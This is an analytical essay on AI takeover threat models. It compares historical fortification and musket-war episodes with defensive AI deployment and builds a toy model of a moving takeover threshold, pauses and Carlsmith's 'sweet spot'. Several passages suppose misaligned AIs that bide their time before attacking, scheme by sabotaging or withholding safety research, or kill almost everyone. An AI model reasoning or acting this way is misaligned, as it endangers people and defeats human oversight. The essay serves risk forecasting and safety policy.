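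Parrott, in *The Utility of Fortifications in Early Modern Europe*, argues that a fortress was effective only if a field army could relieve it, and that smaller states built fortresses but could not sustain such an army. Pessina concludes, more favorably, that fortresses let a small state resist a much stronger one for a long time. Both conclusions fit what happened at Siena, where the walls gained the defenders nine months that nobody was able to use.

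Patched software and air filters would work like Siena's walls. They could keep a misaligned AI out of many places for a long time, but somebody would still have to find it and shut it down. If nobody could, it might wait until the defenders ran short of something they had to get from outside.

Pessina blames the defeat mostly on politics. After a successful defense of Montalcino in 1553, the French king and part of Siena's ruling class overestimated their chances and rejected the emperor's peace terms.

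### Muskets in New Zealand

The Māori tribes of New Zealand went through a similar change about three centuries later. The first muskets that European traders sold them were unreliable and slow to reload. Around 1807, Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, took some into battle and lost to Ngāti Whātua, who had only traditional weapons.

Ngāpuhi kept buying muskets. They had significant numbers by around 1818, and their leader Hongi Hika acquired 300 more in 1821, according to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website. He defeated tribes around Auckland that year, the Waikato tribes in 1822 and Te Arawa in 1823, even when they retreated into pā, or fortified settlements.

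The other tribes needed muskets too, which were very expensive at first. Keane's *Musket wars* puts the 1820 price of one musket at 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs. At that price, matching Hongi's 300 would have taken 60,000 baskets of potatoes or as many as 4,500 pigs. Tribes reorganized their economies to pay for guns, and the price fell over time.

They also redesigned the pā. The new kind had a light outer fence to slow a charge and, behind it, a stronger fence with a trench from which defenders could shoot. Later builders added angles so that defenders could fire along the fence from the side, and hung bundles of green flax to deaden the shots. The bastion fort used much the same ideas.

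In 1832, ten years after their defeat, the Waikato tribes repelled a Ngāpuhi invasion. By then most tribes were heavily armed, and NZHistory's *End of the wars* says that quick, decisive battles no longer seemed possible. Luck also played a part. Hongi Hika was shot in 1827 and died the following year, and no later Ngāpuhi leader could raise forces as large as his.

Keane thinks the wars that led to this equilibrium probably caused about 20,000 deaths, directly or indirectly, in a population of perhaps 100,000. Some tribes lost their land permanently, because the Native Land Court later fixed tribal boundaries as they stood in 1840, after most of the fighting. Several tribes that had armed to protect themselves also attacked others. The Waikato tribes, for example, invaded Taranaki in 1826, four years after their own defeat.

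In 1835, when quick victories were already ending on the mainland, two tribes invaded the Chatham Islands and conquered the Moriori, a pacifist people. Unlike the mainland tribes, the Moriori had not had ten years to buy weapons and redesign their defenses.

The historian Angela Ballara argues that the wars continued older disputes and would have happened without muskets, though muskets made them more destructive. She and James Belich also think potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed than muskets did, because they gave war parties the food to travel long distances.

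### The order in which it tends to happen

| Defenders | Attackers' advantage | Time until defenders had an effective answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian states, 1494 | Mobile siege guns | 10 to 30 years for forts, nine months for an alliance | Long, expensive sieges |
| European nobles, 1450–1550 | The king's guns | None they could afford alone | Lasting loss of power to the crown |
| Siena, 1554–1555 | A much larger army | Forts in place, no relief army | Surrender |
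| Waikato tribes, 1822 | Hundreds of muskets | About 10 years | Successful defense, and conquests of their own |
| Moriori, 1835 | Experienced invaders from the musket wars | None in time | Conquest |

In both Italy and New Zealand, people had known about the weapon for years before it was good enough, or common enough, to matter. One side then won a series of quick victories. Its surviving enemies acquired the weapon too and rebuilt their defenses around it, and fighting became slower and less decisive. But only those who could afford to adapt in this way did so, and their adapting didn't restore what others had already lost.

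That is a typical order of events, and it supports the weak forecast that defensive AI will raise the threshold for takeover. It gives much less support to the strong forecast that the threshold will stay out of reach, because some defenders in both countries lost before they could adapt. Two regions are also far too few to estimate a probability, and they are famous partly because the attackers' success was so shocking, while people write less about weapons that achieved nothing against a prepared defender.

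### Does the balance rarely change?

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues for optimism from long-run statistics rather than single wars. The yearly rate of death in war varied a lot between 1400 and 2013 but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers taking over the world. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok thinks this puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI to be different.

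His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that favors attack or defense doesn't necessarily favor one side.

Money may also limit how far the balance moves. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* describes a case where $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would then pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the carriers it saves. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts in which attackers improve and defenders don't. But the argument assumes that the defender has the money, and Siena couldn't pay for an army even with everything at stake. It also assumes that a countermeasure exists and that there is time to build it.

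Critics have questioned whether deaths measure the offense-defense balance at all, and Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, gives strong evidence that they do not. He argues that defense had the advantage in Europe between 1648 and 1789, when wars lasted for years, and that offense was stronger between 1815 and 1914, when they were short and decisive. Yet wars were more common and on average bloodier in the earlier period. One reason he gives is that rulers start fewer wars when offense is strong, because they could lose everything. When defense had the advantage, a ruler could fight at the edges of his territory with little fear of losing his capital.

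Fearon also distinguishes the offense-defense balance from the balance of power, though Tabarrok's critics often treat them as one. The offense-defense balance compares attacking with defending when both sides make the best use of a technology. Getting the technology first changes the balance of power. Many people say tanks favored offense in the 1930s, when Germany understood them better than its opponents. But during the Cold War, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had large tank forces in Europe, many analysts thought defense had the advantage.

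Muskets illustrate this distinction. They gave Ngāpuhi enormous power while other tribes had few, but much less power once every tribe had them. Tabarrok could therefore be right that the offense-defense balance seldom moves far, and an attacker with a lead could still win. His statistics are less reassuring about AI takeover than they look, because the danger comes mostly from an attacker's lead.

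*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* raises the most important objection here, that a temporary advantage may be enough. Even if conquerors eventually face equal opponents, that does little for the people they have already conquered. The essay suggests looking at territory instead of deaths. Four states (Russia, Canada, China and the United States) now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago almost certainly controlled far less than 1 percent. Better weapons are only one possible reason for this change, along with farming, trade and writing. Still, a steady death rate is compatible with larger societies having absorbed many smaller ones.

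*You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* argues that each pair of opponents and each aim has its own balance, so a change that helps in one conflict can have no effect on another or make it worse. In Italy, the balance between large states settled within a few decades, but the balance between kings and nobles shifted permanently. Similarly, companies and governments with their own advanced AI might end up roughly secure against one another, while everyone else depends on them for protection.

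### How far the analogy holds for AI

Survivors wrote most of the historical record, so it can overstate how often defenders adapted. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 societies faced an enemy with a new weapon and 60 of them adapted. If 54 of those 60 left good records but only 12 of the other 40 did, a historian relying on those records would count 54 successes in 66 cases and conclude that defenders adapt 82 percent of the time, when the true rate is 60 percent.

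The record also cannot contain an event that would have ended it. In the comments on Tabarrok's post, the writer Gwern points out that states could probably build nuclear weapons capable of making much of the earth uninhabitable, and that no one could learn this from statistics on past wars. Fewer than ten countries have ever been in a position to consider building such weapons, so the fact that none has done so is weak evidence that none will.

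States have had little use for such weapons because they want somewhere to live afterward. Charles VIII wanted to rule Naples, and the victors in New Zealand gained land. Besiegers often let a garrison march home if it surrendered, because they wanted to keep the town intact and save time and lives. An AI that no longer needed people could use methods that no human conqueror would, such as making the air unbreathable, and it would not have to defend itself against the same weapon. This difference undermines Tabarrok's explanation more than any other. It matters less for an AI that still relies on people to run its power stations and make its chips, as the first AI capable of a serious attempt might well do.

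Past conquerors also moved slowly compared with what people fear from AI, but Charles still reached Naples long before anyone had built a mature bastion fort. If AI made attack and defense both ten times faster, the attack might still come before the new defenses. One commenter on Tabarrok's post worries that some steps in defense won't speed up because people have to carry them out. Suppose a campaign once took a year and defenders took ten years to adapt. If AI makes the campaign 100 times faster and adaptation only 10 times faster, the attacker finishes in under four days and the defenders still need a year.

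Defenders can copy software much faster than earlier defenders could build forts or trade potatoes for muskets, but they still need time to put it to use.

In both Italy and New Zealand, defenders had time to adapt because the attacker couldn't attack everyone at once. Charles had one army, and Hongi Hika fought his rivals one after another over several years. An AI that can copy itself and needs only access to computers could attack many countries in the same week, leaving nobody to form a coalition like the League of Venice.

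Finally, walls and muskets have no aims of their own, but the people who use them do. Defenders have long had to rely on protectors who might change sides, and the builders of ancient and medieval fortifications worried about treachery as well as assault. But the soldiers in different fortresses had different commanders, families and paymasters, and a traitor who opened the gate at one did not open the others. If every fortress in Italy had been garrisoned by copies of the same soldier, one successful bribe could have opened all of them.

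## What a moving threshold does to forecasts

In Italy and New Zealand, how long attackers kept their advantage depended on both their weapons and how quickly their enemies adapted. The date at which an AI could take over also depends on how quickly defenders adapt. Most AI forecasts estimate $C_t$, by predicting when AI will reach some level of capability, such as doing a software engineer's job. Takeover becomes possible when $C_t$ reaches $T(s_t)$, so forecasting that date also requires forecasting what defenders will have deployed by then.

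### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that frontier capability starts at zero and grows by one unit a year, so $C_t = t$, and that taking over today's humanity requires a capability of 3. Defenders deploy frontier capability after a lag of $L$ years, which covers everything that delays them, including the attacker's lead and the time defenders need to put AI to use. Each unit they deploy raises the takeover threshold by $k$. Suppose also, as a worst case, that the frontier system is misaligned.

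Once defenders have started to deploy AI, the threshold is

$$T_t = 3 + k(t - L),$$

and frontier capability reaches it at

$$t^* = \frac{3 - kL}{1 - k}$$

years, for $k$ below 1 and $L$ up to 3. Someone who forecasts only capability, and compares it with today's humanity, would say year 3. The model gives other dates:

| Effect of each deployed unit ($k$) | Lag in years ($L$) | Takeover becomes possible |
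|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Year 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Year 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | Year 3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | Year 11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | Year 21 |
| −0.2 | 1 | Year 2.7 |

Defenders with a three-year lag gain nothing, because AI reaches the original threshold just as they begin to deploy. In the last row, deployment weakens society, for example because people give AI agents control of systems they used to run themselves. Takeover then becomes possible about four months earlier than in the fixed baseline.

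If $k$ is 1 or more and the lag is under three years, AI never reaches the threshold. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* expresses hope for a similar outcome, in which defensive AI decisively shifts the balance in the most important domains. It suggests that people may then have less need for measures that are hard to coordinate, such as pauses.

The crossing date is very sensitive to $k$. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 0.8 delays the crossing by six years, and raising it to 0.9 delays it by another ten. Nobody can measure the real equivalent of $k$ nearly that precisely, so a forecaster who could predict capability to the month might still be wrong by a decade about the timing of takeover. A higher $k$ also magnifies errors in the starting threshold. If the threshold starts at 4 instead of 3, the crossing comes $1/(1-k)$ years later, which is two years when $k$ is 0.5 and ten years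 when $k$ is 0.9.

In reality, the tenth unit of defensive AI probably adds less protection than the first. The model can show which quantities matter, but its dates are not forecasts.

### Why faster progress makes a fixed lag costlier

If capability grows by $r$ units a year, defenders with a lag of $L$ years are $rL$ units behind, and the crossing comes at

$$t^* = \frac{3 - krL}{r(1-k)}.$$

With $k = 0.5$ and a lag of one year:

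| Speed of progress ($r$) | How far behind defenders are | Capability at the crossing | Takeover becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 units | 5.5 | Year 11 |
| 1 | 1 unit | 5 | Year 5 |
| 2 | 2 units | 4 | Year 2 |
| 3 | 3 units | 3 | Year 1 |

If progress doubled in speed and the lag halved, the crossing would move from year 5 to year 2.5. If progress doubled but the lag stayed at one year, the crossing would come in year 2, because the defenders' equipment would be two units out of date instead of one. At triple speed, a one-year lag would leave defenders as far behind as a three-year lag did at the original speed. AI could shorten the lag, but as with the water utility, much of it consists of contracts and scheduled shutdowns that better AI doesn't bring forward.

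Buterin said that his arguments for defense become more compelling if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive. Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines leave more room to develop and deploy defensive technology. How much more room they leave depends on why they are longer. If progress is slower throughout, defenders are less far behind at every stage. If AI progress starts five years later but goes at the same speed, AI in the model also crosses the threshold five years later, and defenders are no better prepared.

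Defenders do gain from a delay in AI progress if some of their preparations don't depend on new AI, such as installing air filters and backup generators. Suppose this work raises the threshold by 0.1 a year from the beginning. With $k = 0.5$ and a one-year lag, a five-year delay then postpones the crossing by six and a quarter years, with the extra year and a quarter coming from preparations made during the delay.

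### When a halt closes the danger window

With $k = 0.5$ and a lag of one year, a danger window opens in year 5. It stays open as long as progress continues, because capability grows twice as fast as the threshold.

Now suppose every developer stops improving frontier AI in year 5.4. The most capable AI stays at 5.4, while defenders keep deploying what already exists. The threshold is 5.2 at the halt and reaches 5.4 in year 5.8, which closes the window about ten months after it opened. The threshold then rises to 5.7, by which time defenders have deployed everything.

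In general, if capability halts at $h$, the threshold can rise to at most $3 + kh$. The window closes only if that maximum is higher than $h$, so the halt has to come before capability reaches $3/(1-k)$, which is 6 in this example.

| Year of the halt | Window opens | Window closes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | Never | – |
| 5.4 | Year 5 | Year 5.8 |
| 5.8 | Year 5 | Year 6.6 |
| 6 or later | Year 5 | Never |

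Stopping at year 5.8 instead of 5.4 doubles the length of the window, and waiting until year 6 makes it permanent unless people find another way to raise the threshold. People would have trouble telling these cases apart at the time because they would need to know $k$. A brief halt may also not be enough. A three-month pause at year 5.4 would end too soon, because the threshold takes almost five months to catch up.

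An AI might not attack as soon as it can. In episode *50* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland explains that the misaligned AIs of *AI 2027* wait until they are extremely likely to survive without people. Waiting makes sense while frontier AI is improving, because in the model its margin over the threshold grows by half a unit a year. If that improvement is halted, the margin starts to shrink, and an AI that has been waiting has a reason to attack before the margin disappears. Halting inside a danger window could therefore provoke the attack that people hoped to prevent, a risk they avoid by halting before the window opens.

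A halt can also fail because of what people do with existing AI. If $k$ is −0.2 and developers stop at a capability of 2.6, just short of the crossing, takeover still becomes possible in year 3, because people keep handing the AI control and this lowers the threshold to the AI's capability. In that case, a ban on training better models would have to come with limits on what people let existing models run.

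### Defenders in AI 2027 and later forecasts

*AI 2027* is named for the year its AIs reach a capability level. Lifland told AXRP that the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years for AI to automate essentially all human work, although lead author Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved later by publication. In the scenario, the misaligned AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. So even in a scenario where defenders do badly, the AIs attack three years after reaching that capability, and they spend those years building the robots and industry they will need.

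The scenario's supplements forecast computing power, security, timelines, takeoff speed and the AIs' goals, but not how well the rest of the world could resist. Kokotajlo assumes that the leading companies would have no aligned rival left by then. In the model, this assumption makes $k$ close to zero, because the attacker makes most of what defenders deploy.

Finnveden suggested that different companies' AIs could run different military units. Kokotajlo accepted that the United States could build up its industry and weapons in a way that would still work if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He predicted that it wouldn't, because doing so would slow the country down against China, US leaders had already decided in late 2027 that the AIs were aligned, and the AIs would be superhumanly good at lobbying. These are forecasts about politics, and a reader can accept every capability date in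 *AI 2027* and still reject them.

The speed of the takeoff also matters a great deal. In most industries, defenses that are a year out of date would be respectable. But if AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, a hospital with that lag would still be using AI from the start of the takeoff when superintelligence arrived.

In the scenario's happier ending, the leading company uses a few months' lead to switch to a safer way of building AI, and this works. Lifland says the team tried for some time to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the necessary geopolitics seem realistic. That is some evidence that a long slowdown is hard to arrange once a takeoff like theirs is under way, though the team was working within a scenario it had already built around a race.

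The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from Kokotajlo and Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, describes a model that predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is good for forecasting because it refers to a choice that a company could face. But it concerns only $C_t$, since a company could reach that point whether or not hospitals had repaired their software.

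The update reports slightly shorter timelines, but takeover may not be nearer by the same amount. It may be nearer by more if the forecasters now expect faster progress and defenders' lag hasn't changed, or no nearer at all if defenders have deployed more than the forecasters assumed.

The AI Futures Project's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, pays much more attention to preparation. It describes what the organization thinks should happen and is explicitly not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the two countries agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and people spend the decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo said that a delay gives society more time to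 prepare.

To estimate roughly how much those ten years could matter, suppose that progress from 2026 to superintelligence is steady and that a defender is always two years behind. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, the defender is at that point behind by half of the total progress, compared with only a seventh if it arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo can therefore expect defenders to lose in *AI 2027* and think they have a reasonable chance in *AI 2040* without contradicting himself.

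### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Slowing down may be more valuable at some capability levels than at others. Carlsmith's 2025 essay "AI for AI safety" describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can already contribute a great deal to safety but, "given our countermeasures", could not yet take over the world. He considers this an especially important place to slow down. This safety work includes alignment research, monitoring other AI, evaluating risks, cybersecurity and hardening society against attack.

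The upper limit of the sweet spot is a relative requirement because it is defined "given our countermeasures". Suppose AI in the model becomes radically useful at a capability of 2. If defenders deploy nothing, the sweet spot runs from 2 to 3. With $k = 0.5$ and a lag of one year, it runs from 2 to 5. If deployment weakens society ($k = -0.2$), the sweet spot ends at 2.7. Defenders who use AI well inside the sweet spot therefore widen it, so they can use better AI before capability reaches the dangerous range.

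There is no sweet spot if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, gives a reason to expect the opposite order. He thinks an AI able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. So for at least some period before a takeover, somebody probably has AI with that ability. The argument is plausible, but it leaves open how long that period lasts and whether people can get the AI to do the work.

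If the AI is secretly trying to gain power, it may sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Some people argue that any AI capable of serious science at the level of top humans would do this by default. Carlsmith is less sure. He thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and like Barak and Edelman, he expects AI with only short-term goals to be useful. If necessary, he would consider temporarily using AIs that might be scheming, but only for work that people can check very thoroughly, and he says the idea should scare us.

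*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even research by AIs that aren't scheming could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments. AI research is optimized for human approval more strongly than human research is, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to notice. AIs with the same weights and training will also make related mistakes, so many studies may provide much less independent evidence than they appear to. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people would then unintentionally deploy misaligned AI.

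In the model, this is like believing that $k$ is 0.5 when it is really zero. People would expect the danger window to open in year 5, but it would open in year 3.

The objection applies less to some kinds of safety work than to others. Carlsmith thinks conceptual alignment research, which people judge mostly by thinking about it, is unusually hard to evaluate. He is less worried about cybersecurity and forecasting. If an AI claims to have fixed a flaw in a hospital's software, people can test the fix by attacking it. Defenders may therefore still widen the sweet spot by hardening ordinary targets, even if automated alignment research falls short.

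The sweet spot could also be very short. At the model's original speed, AI takes three years to go from 2 to 5. If AI progresses three times as fast and the lag is still one year, the sweet spot ends at 3, and AI passes through it in four months.

Beyond the upper limit, an AI could take over if it chose to. Carlsmith distinguishes controlling an AI's options from controlling its motivations. Countermeasures limit its options, so once they are no longer enough, people depend on the AI not wanting to take over. That might still turn out well, but people would be relying on alignment research they had less time to check.

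### Which capabilities come first

Carlsmith warns against treating AI capability as a single quantity, because people can steer its development as well as speed it up or slow it down, for example by promoting narrow systems or systems that pursue only short-term goals. He cites Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build "tool AI" instead of AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability, but expects this to sacrifice more of AI's benefits than its supporters hope.

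Even if people eventually want every kind of AI, the order of release can matter. Suppose developers will release two kinds, each over two years. The first repairs software and raises the threshold by 0.5 for each unit deployed. The second runs systems that people used to run and lowers the threshold by 0.2 for each unit. Frontier capability still grows by one unit a year, and deployment still takes a year.

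If the software-repairing AI comes first, the threshold reaches 4 in year 3 before it starts to fall, and takeover becomes possible in year 3.8. If the other kind comes first, takeover becomes possible in year 2.7, before anyone has used AI to repair anything. The two cases differ only in the order of the planned releases.

One general model can now do both jobs, so a company often can't release a separate product for each. It can still decide which uses to allow first. For instance, it could let customers use a model to search their source code a year before it lets them use the same model to administer their networks.

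Forecasters could help by giving separate dates for separate abilities, such as hacking and running an economy without people. A single date for "artificial general intelligence" hides any time defenders might have between one ability and the next.

### What a slowdown buys

A pause lets defenders deploy what already exists, but in the model this benefit ends after $L$ years, when they have caught up with the halted frontier. The water utility with an 18-month lag, facing an attacker with a six-month lead, would need two years to catch up. Any added protection from a longer pause would have to come from alignment research, better ways of using the same AI, or ordinary construction.

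If progress later resumes at the old speed, defenders fall behind again. With $k = 0.5$ and a one-year lag, a one-year pause that begins in year 4 delays the crossing by one year, from year 5 to year 6. If the same pause begins in year 4.8, the crossing moves to year 6.4, because defenders raise the threshold to 5.4 before frontier AI starts to improve again.

Although this seems to favor pausing as late as possible inside the sweet spot, people who are unsure where the danger window begins should pause earlier. Delaying the pause gains them at most half a year, and if they misjudge the threshold, they may pause inside the danger window. Carlsmith gives another reason to pause early. If AI makes biological attacks easier and defenses don't keep up, each year of a pause becomes more dangerous than the last, so it would be better to pause before such AI is widely available.

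Delay has drawbacks even if everyone cooperates. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis in which Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. Safe superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, and some of them die during each year of delay, so Bostrom generally favors pauses of a few years at most. In his analysis, whether to keep waiting depends on how fast the risk from AI is falling, even if that risk starts at 99 percent.

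Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and so favors longer delays. He uses a background death rate of 0.75 percent a year for individuals and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe that doesn't involve AI. On these figures, another year of delay must reduce the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He expects that to be easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The threshold model gives a similar answer for a different reason, since defenders gain most in the first years of a pause, while they are still catching up.

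In practice, a pause would also be incomplete, because governments can monitor large data centers much more easily than they can detect secret work on algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but that automated research could speed it up.

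In the example where developers halt in year 5.4, defenders eventually raise the threshold to 5.7. A secret project that improved from 5.4 to 5.7 would reopen the danger window, but Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent this for at least a few years by controlling computing power. That would be long enough for the utility to catch up if someone secured its funding and signed its contract in that time.

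The way governments enforce a pause can affect defenders too. If they allow some progress to continue, they need to check each new system's safety, and international checks might show rivals how the system works, which could help secret projects. Governments could avoid this problem by putting all frontier development into one project, but that would concentrate power, which Carlsmith counts among his main worries about pauses. It would also remove the independent developers that Buterin wants defenders to be able to turn to. If that project produced a misaligned AI, the pause would have delayed it but left fewer people able to resist it.
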